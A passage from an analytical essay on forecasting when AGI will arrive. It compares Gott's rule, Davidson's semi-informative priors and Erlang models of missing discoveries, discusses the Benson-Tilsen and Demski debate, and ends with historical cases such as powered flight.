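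The physicist Richard Gott reached the same formula by a different route. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that the timing of his visit was not special. He therefore had a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's history. If he was, the Wall would last between one third of its present age and three times its present age into the future, which is between 2⅔ and 24 years. It fell twenty years later. Gott's general rule gives a chance of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last at least Y times its present age into the future. If the search for AGI has lasted n years, the chance that it lasts at least another m years is 1/(1 + m/n), or n/(m + n), which is Sevilla and Erdil's formula.

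Caves (2000), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, gives examples in which Gott's rule is plainly wrong. The rule gives a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. In another example, a prisoner knows that gas will fill his cell thirty minutes after a timer starts, and he sees that twenty have passed. The rule gives him a one in three chance of surviving another forty minutes, although he knows he has only ten.

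Caves, a physicist, thinks the reasoning fails once the observer knows how old the thing is. A visitor who doesn't know the Wall's age can reasonably treat every division of its life into past and future as equally likely. But once she learns that it is eight years old, she should take what she already believed about how long such walls last and rule out every total duration under eight years. Gott's rule gives the right answer only if her earlier beliefs made the probability density of a total duration T proportional to 1/T².

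A prior of this shape gives each tenfold span of durations a tenth of the weight of the span before it, whereas a prior proportional to 1/T would give every span equal weight. Sevilla and Erdil's virtual success accounts for the whole difference, so the formula m/(m + n) assumes from the start that very long searches are unlikely.

Suppose a forecaster uses 1/T instead and, to keep the total probability finite, assumes that the search will take less than 10,000 years. After seventy years without success, she gives 9% to "5 to 50 years", 37% to "100 to 1,000 years" and 45% to longer waits. If she lowers the limit to 1,000 years, which is just as arbitrary, the first two figures rise to 18% and 67%.

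Caves concludes that Gott's rule is reasonable only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. That condition fits AGI better than it fits birthdays, because people disagree about the time scale for AGI. Still, forecasters know something about how long ambitious research usually takes, and a formula based only on the years since 1956 ignores that knowledge.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

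Davidson's method brings some of that knowledge back. His definition of AGI is the usual one, except that the AI must also cost no more than a human doing the same work. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly reports of the resources going into AI research and the news that AGI has not arrived. The method has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success one would have given the first year of research, before seeing any failures.
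- The number of virtual successes determines how fast that estimate falls as failures accumulate. A lower number means a faster fall.
- The start date determines which failures count.
- The definition of a trial determines whether progress towards AGI depends on years, researchers or computing.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Suppose someone starts at 1/100 and sees fifty years of failure. With one virtual success her estimate falls to 1/150, with ten it falls only to 1/105, and with a tenth of one it falls to 1/600. Davidson finds the last two reactions unreasonable and prefers a v between 0.5 and 1.

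Setting it at 1 makes the first-trial probability easier to interpret, because a value of 1/N then implies an even chance of success within the first N − 1 years. Someone who chooses 1/300 thinks that, as of 1956, AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

Davidson bases his choice on four reference classes. The one he considers most relevant is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven examples, with a median completion time of 75 years, but discounts the list heavily because it consists of successes. From this class, he derives a cautious estimate of 1/300, an optimistic one of 1/50 and a lower limit of 1/3,000.

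The other classes mostly limit how high the estimate can go. Scientists are trying to build many transformative technologies at once, and if each had a first-trial probability much above 1/100, we would expect implausibly many breakthroughs per decade. Developments that transform work and society have been so rare that he sets an upper limit of 1/130. Mathematical conjectures, which he considers the least informative class, give about 1/170.

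Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and says that people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His preferred range is 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. His reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. The ancient ambitions would lower the estimate considerably, since most remain unfulfilled after thousands of years. But for most of that time hardly anyone worked on them with adequate tools, and people reached the moon soon after they began serious work on rockets.

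Davidson's central estimate gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036, assuming yearly trials, a 1956 start and one virtual success. The table compares several priors as of 2026. All but the last use yearly or continuous time and one virtual success.

| Prior | Under 5 years | 5 to 50 years | 50 to 100 years | 100 to 1,000 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m/(m + n), starting in 1956 | 7% | 35% | 17% | 35% | 7% |
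| m/(m + n), starting in 2012 | 26% | 52% | 10% | 11% | 1% |
| First-trial probability 1/100, from 1956 | 3% | 20% | 14% | 48% | 14% |
| First-trial probability 1/300, from 1956 | 1% | 11% | 9% | 52% | 27% |
| First-trial probability 1/1,000, from 1956 | 0.5% | 4% | 4% | 40% | 52% |
| Equal weight per tenfold span, up to 10,000 years | 1% | 9% | 7% | 37% | 45% |

With Davidson's central value, "100 to 1,000 years" is nearly five times as likely as "5 to 50 years". If the count starts in 2012, the shorter answer is more likely by about the same ratio. The seventy years of failure are the same in both cases, but the forecasts differ because the forecasters made different assumptions about how hard AGI is and which years count.

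None of the first five priors gives either answer a probability close to 80%, although both are presented as 80% intervals. Under all five priors, the upper end of the 80% interval is 81 times the lower end, and no formula of this kind can give a tenfold range a probability above 52%. Anyone who is 80% confident in either answer must therefore have evidence beyond the lack of success so far.

### Counting researchers and computing instead of years

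A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because many more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of a trial, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI and a 1% increase in the most computing anyone has used to develop an AI system. He uses percentages because nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much effort AGI requires.

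If research grows at a steady percentage rate, every year contains about the same number of these trials, so growth brings the forecast forward only if AI research is growing faster than research usually does. American research grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson estimates from the number of published papers that AI research is growing by about 11% a year, so it completes about two and a half times as many trials each year as a typical field. This raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

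The calculation based on computing requires more guesswork. Between 1956 and 2020, the price of a unit of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion. Davidson assumes that it will fall by another factor of 100 by 2036, and that the most expensive training run will then cost between $100 million and $100 billion. The largest run he considered in 2020, GPT-3's, cost about $4.6 million. He also has to convert computing into an equivalent amount of research, and estimates from an OpenAI study of image recognition that one doubling of total research is equivalent to about five doublings of computing. On these assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 10%.

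Davidson raises this to 15% by averaging in estimates based on biology. These compare the computing used to develop AI with the computation in a human brain over thirty years of life, or in all the nervous systems that took part in evolution. He calls these comparisons highly speculative and says he doesn't literally believe any of them. The increase also depends on ignoring most of the failures since 1956, on the grounds that computers were too weak for them to count.

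His overall estimate starts with 30% weight on each of the three definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduces the weight on any version under which AGI was likely by 2020. The table gives the results, including a low case that combines several cautious assumptions and a high case that combines several aggressive ones.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, yearly trials | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
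| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary of the report, the central forecast reaches a 10% chance of AGI in about 2044 and 50% only after 2100. Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain.

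Davidson means these figures as a starting point. His method deliberately ignores what AI systems can and can't do, which many people would consider the most important evidence. It is also insensitive to modest changes in the definition of AGI, because nobody's judgement about reference classes is precise enough to distinguish them. This is a serious limitation because AGI is so loosely defined.

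### Where a very low probability has to come from

Davidson concludes that researchers' long record of failure can't show that AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon, though people often argue that it does. In his framework, a probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% has to come mainly from an expectation, held before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The arithmetic mostly supports him. A forecaster who started at 1 in 1,000 would have given AGI a 1.6% chance in the first sixteen years of research. After 64 years of failure, she gives it a 1.5% chance in the next sixteen. The failures have barely changed her estimate because she expected them. Someone who started with Laplace's 1 in 2 has lowered their estimate much more after the same failures, but still gives AGI a 20% chance over the same period. It would take about 300 years of failure to bring that sixteen-year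 estimate down to 5%.

People who thought in 1956 that AGI would turn out to be either very easy or extremely hard are an exception. Decades of failure have ruled out "very easy", so they should now think it is extremely hard. Davidson's framework represents their view with a very low number of virtual successes. With a tenth of a virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 2%. Davidson considers this reaction to the failures too strong because nobody knew in 1956 that those were the only two possibilities. A sceptic could disagree without making a mathematical error, since this is a judgement about what people had reason to believe.

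Davidson allows another exception for people who have evidence that his method does not use. If they can measure how far away AGI is and how fast researchers are approaching it, they may have good reason to assign it a very low probability.

Davidson's conclusion is also less damaging to sceptics than it may seem. With yearly trials, his central value of 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 and only 2.6% over the ten years from 2026. It too implies that AGI would probably take hundreds of years. A sceptic who puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 2% therefore disagrees very little with his simplest model.

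The forecast of "100 to 1,000 years" requires much more pessimism. Under the earlier bell curve, it gives AGI only about a 2% chance of arriving in the next fifty years. A forecaster using one virtual success needs a first-trial probability of about 1/2,400 to reach that figure, close to the 1/3,000 that Davidson considers the lowest defensible value. She must have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than two thousand years. Even then, only a quarter of her probability falls between 100 and 1,000 years, and about 70% falls later. She needs some other evidence to be confident that AGI is at least a century away but will arrive within a thousand years.

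### When to start counting

The start date strongly affects the result of the simple formula but has little effect on Davidson's. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2012 raises the probability assigned to "5 to 50 years" only from 11% to 12%. The change is small because someone who expected a long search learns little from either fourteen or seventy years of failure.

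A late start makes more difference when the forecaster is also optimistic. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as he estimates the human brain has. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, this start gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 if he uses yearly trials, 25% if he counts researchers and 28% if he counts computing.

A critic could instead start the count in 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since the earliest societies. If every year counts equally, the chance of human-level AI by 2036 falls to about 0.2%, even with a first-trial probability of 1/100. Davidson replies that a year in the ancient world brought far less technological progress than a year does today. When he weights past years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 count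 for only 139 to 220 modern years. The chance is then 4% to 5% with the same first-trial probability.

The 2012 start has a different weakness. People choose it because AI began improving quickly around then, so they are using evidence of progress to set a prior that is supposed to exclude such evidence. If they later raise their forecast because of the same progress, they count it twice. A better argument for 2012 is that earlier researchers lacked the computing power to succeed, so their failures are weak evidence of how hard AGI is. But this assumes that computing power was the main obstacle. If AGI mostly needs new ideas, decades of failure on weak computers remain relevant.

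### Whether a "first trial" makes sense

AI research doesn't look like a series of independent trials. Nobody could have built AGI in 1956, later researchers build on earlier work, and the chance of success surely changes from year to year. A critic might conclude that the probability of success in the first year is meaningless as a basis for a forecast.

Davidson agrees that the assumption is false but denies that the forecast depends on it. The trials are a convenient way to produce a spread of possible durations, and a forecaster can choose that spread directly. She can estimate the chance that a new field with this goal would succeed within fifty or a hundred years, then set the first-trial probability to match, such as 1/300 for a 25% chance within a century. This also solves the problem of units, because monthly trials then start with a lower probability.

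He also compares his model with versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those versions give almost no chance of success in the early years. When he sets both kinds of model to have the same chance of success within the first hundred years, their yearly probabilities are within a factor of two of each other after about fifty years.

That comparison assumes that nobody knows how many steps remain, so there may be only one. A forecaster who is sure that several independent steps remain should give a lower probability for the near future. The reply therefore answers the complaint that first trials are meaningless, but not the objection of someone with good reason to think that much is still missing.

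### Tests on mathematical conjectures

A rule for predicting how long hard problems stay unsolved can be tested on problems other than AGI. Mathematical conjectures are good test cases because we usually know when they were proposed and whether they have been proved or refuted.

The research group AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures took to resolve. According to Davidson, it found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. At that rate, half of such conjectures would still be open after about 118 years. Davidson has better data for this reference class than for any other, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. A conjecture is a single precise statement, whereas AGI is a broad set of abilities that thousands of people are paid to improve.

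For *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, Sempere compiled 206 unsolved conjectures in 2022, mostly from Wikipedia's list of open problems, and recorded roughly when each was proposed. He then used the rule to calculate how many would be solved within three, five and ten years. The table compares his 90% ranges with the number expected if AI Impacts' rate applied to the same conjectures.

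| Period | Laplace's rule, 90% range | At 1 in 170 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 | about 4 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | about 6 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 | about 12 |

The two predictions differ enough that the experiment should favour one over the other. If mathematicians solve about a dozen of the problems in ten years, Laplace's rule will have been too optimistic, which is also Davidson's objection to using it for AGI. Sempere says that if the results fall outside the rule's 99% range, he will trust it less in other fields and will try the time-invariant version or add virtual failures. The three-year check was due around the start of 2026, but his post gives no result.

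Even a clear result will need careful interpretation. New methods can settle several conjectures at once, so 206 problems provide less evidence than 206 independent trials would. If AI systems start proving many of them, the count will reflect AI progress as well as the usual pace of mathematics. A rule could also predict the average conjecture well but fail badly on an unusually difficult problem.

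For future work, Davidson suggests testing his method on cases closer to AGI. Someone could collect the technologies that people around 1920 expected to transform the century and check how well calibrated the method would have been on them.

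## Forecasting with an unknown number of missing discoveries

A forecaster who counts only the years since 1956 treats AGI as a single event that has not happened yet. Many people hold the more specific belief that AGI requires an unknown number of ideas that nobody has had yet. A simple model can turn that belief into a timeline.

### A known number of discoveries

Suppose that k discoveries are missing, that researchers must make them one after another, and that AGI arrives with the last one. Suppose also that discoveries come at a steady average rate of λ per year, so the chance of making the next one this year is the same however long the search has lasted. The number of discoveries in t years then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting events that happen at a constant average rate. AGI arrives within t years if the count reaches k, which has probability

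1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

These waiting times follow an Erlang distribution. The average wait is k/λ years, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √k/λ. The table assumes one discovery per decade, so λ is 0.1.

| Missing discoveries | Average wait | Standard deviation | 80% interval | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 1 to 23 years | 99% |
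| 3 | 30 years | 17 years | 11 to 53 years | 88% |
| 10 | 100 years | 32 years | 62 to 142 years | 3% |
| 30 | 300 years | 55 years | 232 to 372 years | under 0.1% |

The spread grows more slowly than the average because quick and slow searches partly cancel out. If a forecaster knew the rate and knew that exactly thirty discoveries were missing, the upper end of their 80% interval would be only 1.6 times the lower end. So unless very few discoveries are missing, an interval as wide as "100 to 1,000 years" must come from not knowing the number of discoveries or the rate.

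### An unknown number

Now suppose the forecaster keeps the rate of one per decade but thinks it equally likely that 1, 3, 10 or 30 discoveries are missing. Her probability for any period is the average of the probabilities in the four cases. The chance of AGI within five years is 39% if one discovery is missing, 1.4% if three are, and practically zero if ten or thirty are, so she gives it about 10%. She gives 37% to "5 to 50 years", nearly all of it from the cases of one and three discoveries. She gives another 37% to "100 to 1,000 years", nearly all of it from the cases of ten and thirty. The other 16% falls between 50 and 100 years. Her median is 58 years, and her 80% interval runs from about 5 to 310 years.

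This forecaster is certain that at least one important idea is missing, but gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years. To be 80% sure of "5 to 50 years" at this rate, she would have to be nearly certain that two or three discoveries were missing. To be 80% sure of "100 to 1,000 years", she would have to put most of her probability on fourteen or more.

The number of missing discoveries and the rate at which they are made both depend on what counts as a discovery. Someone who counts every useful trick should use a larger number and a faster rate than someone who counts only ideas as important as gradient descent. A forecaster who lists many small gaps but assumes that each will take as long as a great discovery will predict a date that is much too late.

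She should also revise her credences as time passes. If ten years go by without AGI and she can't tell whether anyone has made a relevant discovery, her credence that only one discovery was missing at the start falls from 25% to 11%. She then gives AGI a 14% chance of arriving in the following decade, down from 18% for the first. She doesn't need to adjust separately for the seventy years of failure so far, because k counts only the discoveries still missing today.

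Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose 2023 essay set out the "conceptual AGI" view, suggested a mixture of Erlang distributions as a starting point for a model. He roughly guessed a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% in the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075 and a long tail. At one discovery per decade, a forecaster gets close to these figures by putting half her credence on three missing discoveries and a quarter each on ten and thirty. That mixture gives 7% in the first twelve and a half years and 41% in the next 45. This illustrates what a sceptic of short timelines might be assuming, but it doesn't show that three is the right number, because other combinations of number and rate would fit as well.

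### Changing the assumptions

The table varies one assumption at a time, always starting from equal credence in 1, 3, 10 and 30 missing discoveries.

| Assumption | Under 5 years | 5 to 50 years | 50 to 100 years | 100 to 1,000 years | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery per decade, in sequence | 10% | 37% | 16% | 37% | 0% |
| Separate teams seek all of them at once | 11% | 82% | 7% | under 0.1% | 0% |
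| Research goes twice as fast from now on | 18% | 46% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| The rate doubles every 20 years | 11% | 61% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Rate equally likely to be one per decade or one per century | 6% | 23% | 12% | 41% | 18% |
| Each discovery has a 5% chance of being impossible | 10% | 33% | 10% | 12% | 34% |

Working in parallel makes the largest difference. If thirty teams each look for a different discovery, and each needs ten years on average, the last team finishes after an average of about 40 years instead of 300. But this takes thirty teams instead of one. If a single team divides its time among the open problems, the total rate of discovery doesn't change, and neither does the original forecast. It's also impossible to assign a team to an idea that nobody can name yet, and Benson-Tilsen expects many of the insights to depend on earlier ones.

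More researchers could raise the rate of discovery. Carl Shulman has argued that AGI is more likely in years when developers are rapidly increasing the computing they use, because they are quickly working through the range of amounts that might be enough. Benson-Tilsen replied in 2023 that this holds only if every necessary input is growing. He thought the number of people thinking originally about intelligence had grown far less than computing had, since many new researchers were scaling up or varying the same ideas.

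A comment published by the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that researchers will give their full attention to finding a new approach only if scaling stalls. A slowdown in visible progress could then be followed by faster discovery. AI could also do some of the research. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a 2025 post, argues that improving systems within the present approach may not require genuine innovation, because AI agents can check whether an error rate fell or a test score rose. Its author also thinks such an effort might imitate a research industry without getting very far. In this model, AI assistance raises λ only to the extent that it speeds up the missing discoveries.

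The possibility that some necessary discoveries can't be made shifts probability, mostly from later dates, to "never", which is a different forecast from "100 to 1,000 years". If thirty discoveries are needed and each has an independent 5% chance of being impossible, the chance that all thirty are possible is only 21%. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, so "impossible" here would have to mean something narrower, such as an idea that human researchers could never find.

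### Davidson's version with several required goals

Davidson also extended his model to cases where AGI requires meeting several separate goals, such as good memory, good planning and the ability to learn from few examples. He gives each goal its own prior, and the chance of AGI by a given year is the chance that researchers have met all the goals by then. As in his comparison with step-by-step models, he holds the chance of AGI within the first hundred years fixed, because he had already allowed for several goals when he chose that probability.

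Surprisingly, adding goals then raises the forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 4.2% with one goal, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Nobody could have met a hundred goals in the first few years, so the model moves probability from those years to later decades, including the present one.

Like the step-by-step versions, this model assumes only that at least one goal remains. The Erlang model instead starts from a belief about how many discoveries remain today, and a larger number always means a later forecast for AGI.

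Davidson describes another way to reach a very low figure. A forecaster could start with 1/1,000, assume a hundred independent goals, and fix the chance of success within five hundred years rather than one hundred. She would then give AGI a negligible chance in the first century of research. Davidson thinks this view deserves some weight but that nobody has grounds to be confident in it.

Davidson treats the goals as independent, so meeting one easily is no evidence about how hard the next will be. He admits that this is fairly unrealistic. If several goals share the same kind of obstacle, a breakthrough on one should make a forecaster more hopeful about the others. Davidson also left uncertainty about the number of goals for future work, and the Erlang mixture adds it.

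### Whether success on familiar tasks extends to new ones

A forecaster who uses this model has to decide how likely each number of missing discoveries is, including zero. Most people base these estimates on what current AI can do, but they draw very different conclusions from the same performance.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025, Benson-Tilsen asked the researcher Abram Demski to justify forecasting a roughly 50–60% chance of AI capable of runaway self-improvement by about 2030. Demski admitted that his timelines tended to follow whoever he had talked to most recently. His median was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after conversations with Kokotajlo.

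They agreed about much of the evidence. Demski had found no mistakes when a language model explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but it made basic errors when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unusual way. They disagreed about whether steady gains on familiar tasks show that this weakness will soon disappear.

Demski first argued that language models had risen from roughly primary-school writing in 2018 to graduate level in 2024, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped near human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from human-written text. Demski conceded this and offered a stronger argument. Developers had first trained models to imitate text, then to give answers that people preferred, and then to reason their way to answers that a computer could check. The limit on the models' ability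 had moved from what people write to what people can judge, and then to what anyone can test, which may be far above human ability. He expected more changes of this size.

Benson-Tilsen expected AI to keep improving but doubted that the present ideas would be enough for human-level AI. He compared predicting otherwise to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, then predicting that horses would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented other kinds of engine. He also thought much of the recent progress came from extracting what was already in human writing, a source that AI developers had largely used up.

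The carriage example is less damaging to trend forecasts than he suggests. Someone who extrapolated the power of vehicles could have predicted it correctly even if she wrongly assumed that horses would still supply it. A forecast of AGI could likewise be right without identifying the method, because AGI is defined by what it can do. But her forecast would have worked only because inventors kept finding new engines fast enough. For AGI, the pace of discovery is the uncertain quantity λ, which we can't read directly from past test scores.

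Benson-Tilsen also thinks people have drawn only one of the two conclusions they should from language models. When a machine unexpectedly holds a fluent conversation, they should conclude that it is more generally intelligent than they thought, but also that conversation requires less general intelligence. Demski worried about the opposite mistake of defining real creativity as whatever AI hasn't yet done. He saw current models as slightly creative and expected them to improve.

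To make his view testable, Benson-Tilsen predicted that for the next few years language models probably wouldn't invent many concepts that mathematicians found interesting, do insightful science on their own, or match current performance with 300 times less training data. He later said he should perhaps have written 1,000 or 3,000 instead of 300.

AI's results in mathematics have since become harder to dismiss. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author decided the prediction had failed after AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, but found the case more ambiguous on closer inspection. When asked whether AI solutions to open problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, had changed his mind, Benson-Tilsen answered "Very little" and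 added that the results were hard to evaluate. He distinguishes proving a new theorem from inventing a new concept, and said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking concepts from models' reasoning and building theories on them.

He drew that distinction before these results, so he isn't simply changing his standard in response to them. But his position is weaker than it was in 2025. The new theorems are at least some evidence that success can extend beyond familiar tasks, and a forecaster who had treated unsolved problems as out of reach should now assign more probability to small values of k.

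### Repairing shortcomings one at a time

Mateusz, an observer of the debate, compared it to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen could name a shortcoming and Demski could suggest a repair, but at some point Demski should expect shortcomings that nobody had named yet. A confident forecast of AGI soon would then need a theory of intelligence that covered all of them.

Demski replied that researchers who fail to improve an AI system can try again as often as they like, so they don't need to anticipate every problem. Demski also argued that they don't need to fix every problem themselves, because AI that is good enough at AI research could fix the rest while still lacking other human abilities.

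The first reply explains why researchers might eventually succeed without a theory, but not when. However many attempts are allowed, thirty repairs take 300 years on average at one per decade, but only about ten years at a few months each. As reasons to expect quick repairs, Demski points out that AI researchers get fast feedback, since they can build something and see whether it works, and that programmers often speed up an algorithm tenfold through many modest improvements.

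Some repairs may be less general than they look. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the improvement on benchmarks to the billions of dollars developers spend on experts who write examples for particular skills. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose builders programmed specialists' knowledge by hand, and says it moved him slightly towards longer timelines. If every new skill needs its own examples, there could be as many repairs to make as there are human jobs.

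Demski's second reply matters more for the date because it shortens the list. His argument only requires AI to acquire the abilities needed for AI research. Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but thought it unlikely to do much more than double the pace. He argued that most researchers never have an idea of the missing kind in their lifetime, and that ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many. He estimated a less than 4% chance that what companies like OpenAI were already doing would lead to AGI by 2030.

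In the earlier example, a doubling still raises the chance of AGI within five years from 10% to 18%. A tenfold increase would raise it to 48%, close to Demski's own forecast.

More recent assessments draw a similar boundary. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports very rapid progress on software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need little original thinking. Its author raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. Wiblin (2026) is less convinced by the year's evidence and lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Both assessments are compatible with Demski's second reply if AI research consists mainly of checkable work. If it depends on rare conceptual leaps, checkable work could become very fast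 while the leaps still take decades.

Benson-Tilsen's conclusion is milder than his tone. He says that if Demski had given AGI a 15% chance by 2030, he would still have disagreed but wouldn't have found the forecast so strange. He mainly argues that researchers probably need several more ideas, and that there is no strong evidence they have most of the ideas required. An uninformed forecaster should therefore, in his view, spread her probability over a long period, which has to include the next few years.

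### What prominent researchers say is missing

Asking leading researchers what current AI lacks might help estimate k. By late 2025, several of them agreed that current methods needed more than scaling, though they disagreed about how close AGI was.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named three missing breakthroughs: continual learning (learning that continues after training), world models (which predict how an environment will respond to actions), and better reasoning and planning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also expected that new breakthroughs would be needed, and said that making AI training another hundred times larger would not make much difference. He stressed that models generalise much worse than people do.

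Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who have both won the Turing Award for work on machine learning, each published a research plan in 2022. LeCun's plan centres on a system that learns a model of the world, largely by observation, and uses it to plan at several levels of detail. Sutton's centres on an agent that learns continually from its own experience and also plans with a learned model.

World models and planning appear in three of these four accounts, and continual learning in two. Sutskever's generalisation problem may be a symptom of the same gaps or a separate problem. The overlap suggests that these researchers aren't naming weaknesses at random. They agree less about solutions. Sutton wants agents to learn chiefly by acting and receiving rewards, while LeCun gives that kind of learning a small role.

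If the two plans are independent routes to AGI, and either would be enough, their disagreement is a reason to forecast AGI sooner. Applying the original mixture to each route raises the chance of AGI within fifty years from 48% to 72%. Full independence is unlikely, because an obstacle that neither plan anticipates could stop both.

Counting the items on a list is a poor way to estimate k. "Continual learning" might need one idea or ten, and a single idea might solve both it and generalisation. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. We can have a version that masters board games without having the much richer version that he thinks children and evolution use. A researcher's list can also change as systems improve. In an earlier interview, which *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes, Sutskever emphasised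 reliability and compared AI to a self-driving car that seems able to do everything but still has a long way to go.

These researchers also have reasons to describe the gap as one their own work can close. LeCun said in 2024 that reaching human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more, and he has advised people to distrust anyone, including him, who claims to know how to build it within ten years. Sutton gave a 25% chance that researchers would understand intelligence by 2030, though they might still be some way from building it. The researchers' lists are good evidence that k is probably not zero, but they give little reason to prefer a value of three over ten.

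### Whether AGI by 2032 can be ruled out

An essay from October 2025 put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%, and its author was more than 95% confident in that judgement. Under its demanding definition, AGI must match people in reliability, handling new situations, producing original ideas, and learning from few examples. The essay argues that scaling language models won't achieve this, and that even if someone soon found the different approach required, turning it into AGI within seven years would be extremely unlikely.

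A critic who shared the essay's doubts about language models rejected the last step. The critic pointed out that language models went from a few obscure papers in 2018 to passing graduate exams in many subjects seven years later. The right approach to AGI might also already exist in a paper that few people have read, in which case part of the seven years has already passed. The essay's author replied with slower examples, such as the 41 years between the invention of backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, and its famous success in image recognition, but acknowledged relying largely on intuition. One example of seven years and another of 41 don't establish how often the process is fast, but they make odds of less than one in a thousand hard to defend.

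The Erlang model shows how much certainty the essay's figure requires. At one discovery per decade, a single missing discovery has a 50% chance of arriving within seven years. A forecaster with only 1% credence that one discovery is missing therefore gets a 0.5% chance of AGI from that case alone, five times the essay's limit. Someone certain that exactly four were missing would get 0.6%, and someone certain that exactly five were missing would get 0.08%, which is below the limit.

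The essay's best defence is that an idea takes time to become a working system. If that takes six years, only a discovery in the first year would count, and the 1% case contributes just under 0.1%. Alternatively, a rate of one discovery per century would reduce that contribution to 0.07%. But the author would need to be nearly certain of either the long delay or the slow rate, and also that current methods aren't enough. Redwood Research's estimate of almost 30% for full automation of AI research by 2028 concerns a different milestone, but it makes near-certainty about the limits of current methods harder to justify.

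The author's stated confidence is also a problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the judgement is mistaken, and that the probability of AGI by 2032 would then be 10%. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is again well above the limit.

None of this makes AGI by 2032 likely. The mixture that matched Benson-Tilsen's 2023 forecast assigns zero probability to the possibility that exactly one discovery is missing, and it puts the chance of AGI within seven years at 1.7%. That is very sceptical, but it is at least seventeen times the essay's probability.

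## How earlier technologies looked before their science was complete

A forecast based on missing discoveries needs a rate of discovery. Test scores for current AI don't supply one, but the history of invention might. Ben Landau-Taylor thinks this history mainly shows that people can't predict when discoveries will come. In his essay *Against AGI Timelines*, he criticises those who conclude that AGI is near because they can't think of an obstacle, but he considers the arguments for a distant date just as weak. One of his examples is spaceflight, whose early engineers designed some machines that later flew and many that nobody has built.

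Popper tried to prove by logic that nobody can predict new knowledge. Landau-Taylor's claim is about the historical record, so past cases can test both it and his critics' reply that he refutes confident dates but not wide ranges. Powered flight, the nuclear chain reaction, fusion power and spaceflight are useful tests because people made forecasts about each while something important was missing.

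### Powered flight

People expected to fly long before they had the means. Aviation Quotations, a collection of remarks about flying, includes the friar Roger Bacon's description, from about 1250, of a winged machine. In 1809, the English engineer George Cayley was "perfectly confident" that people would soon travel by air. In 1847, a French writer named de Marles concluded that a thousand fruitless attempts had proved that no machine could lift itself.

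Such failures prove more if the task seemed easy at first. Davidson illustrates this with AGI in an online discussion of his report for Open Philanthropy. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and otherwise follows Laplace's rule, which gives the first year a 1 in 2 chance of success. By 2020, she should be 92% sure that AGI is impossible. If she instead gives the first year a 1 in 100 chance, the same failures raise her 20% only to 29%. By the same reasoning, de Marles's thousand attempts were strong evidence only for someone who had expected flight to be easy.

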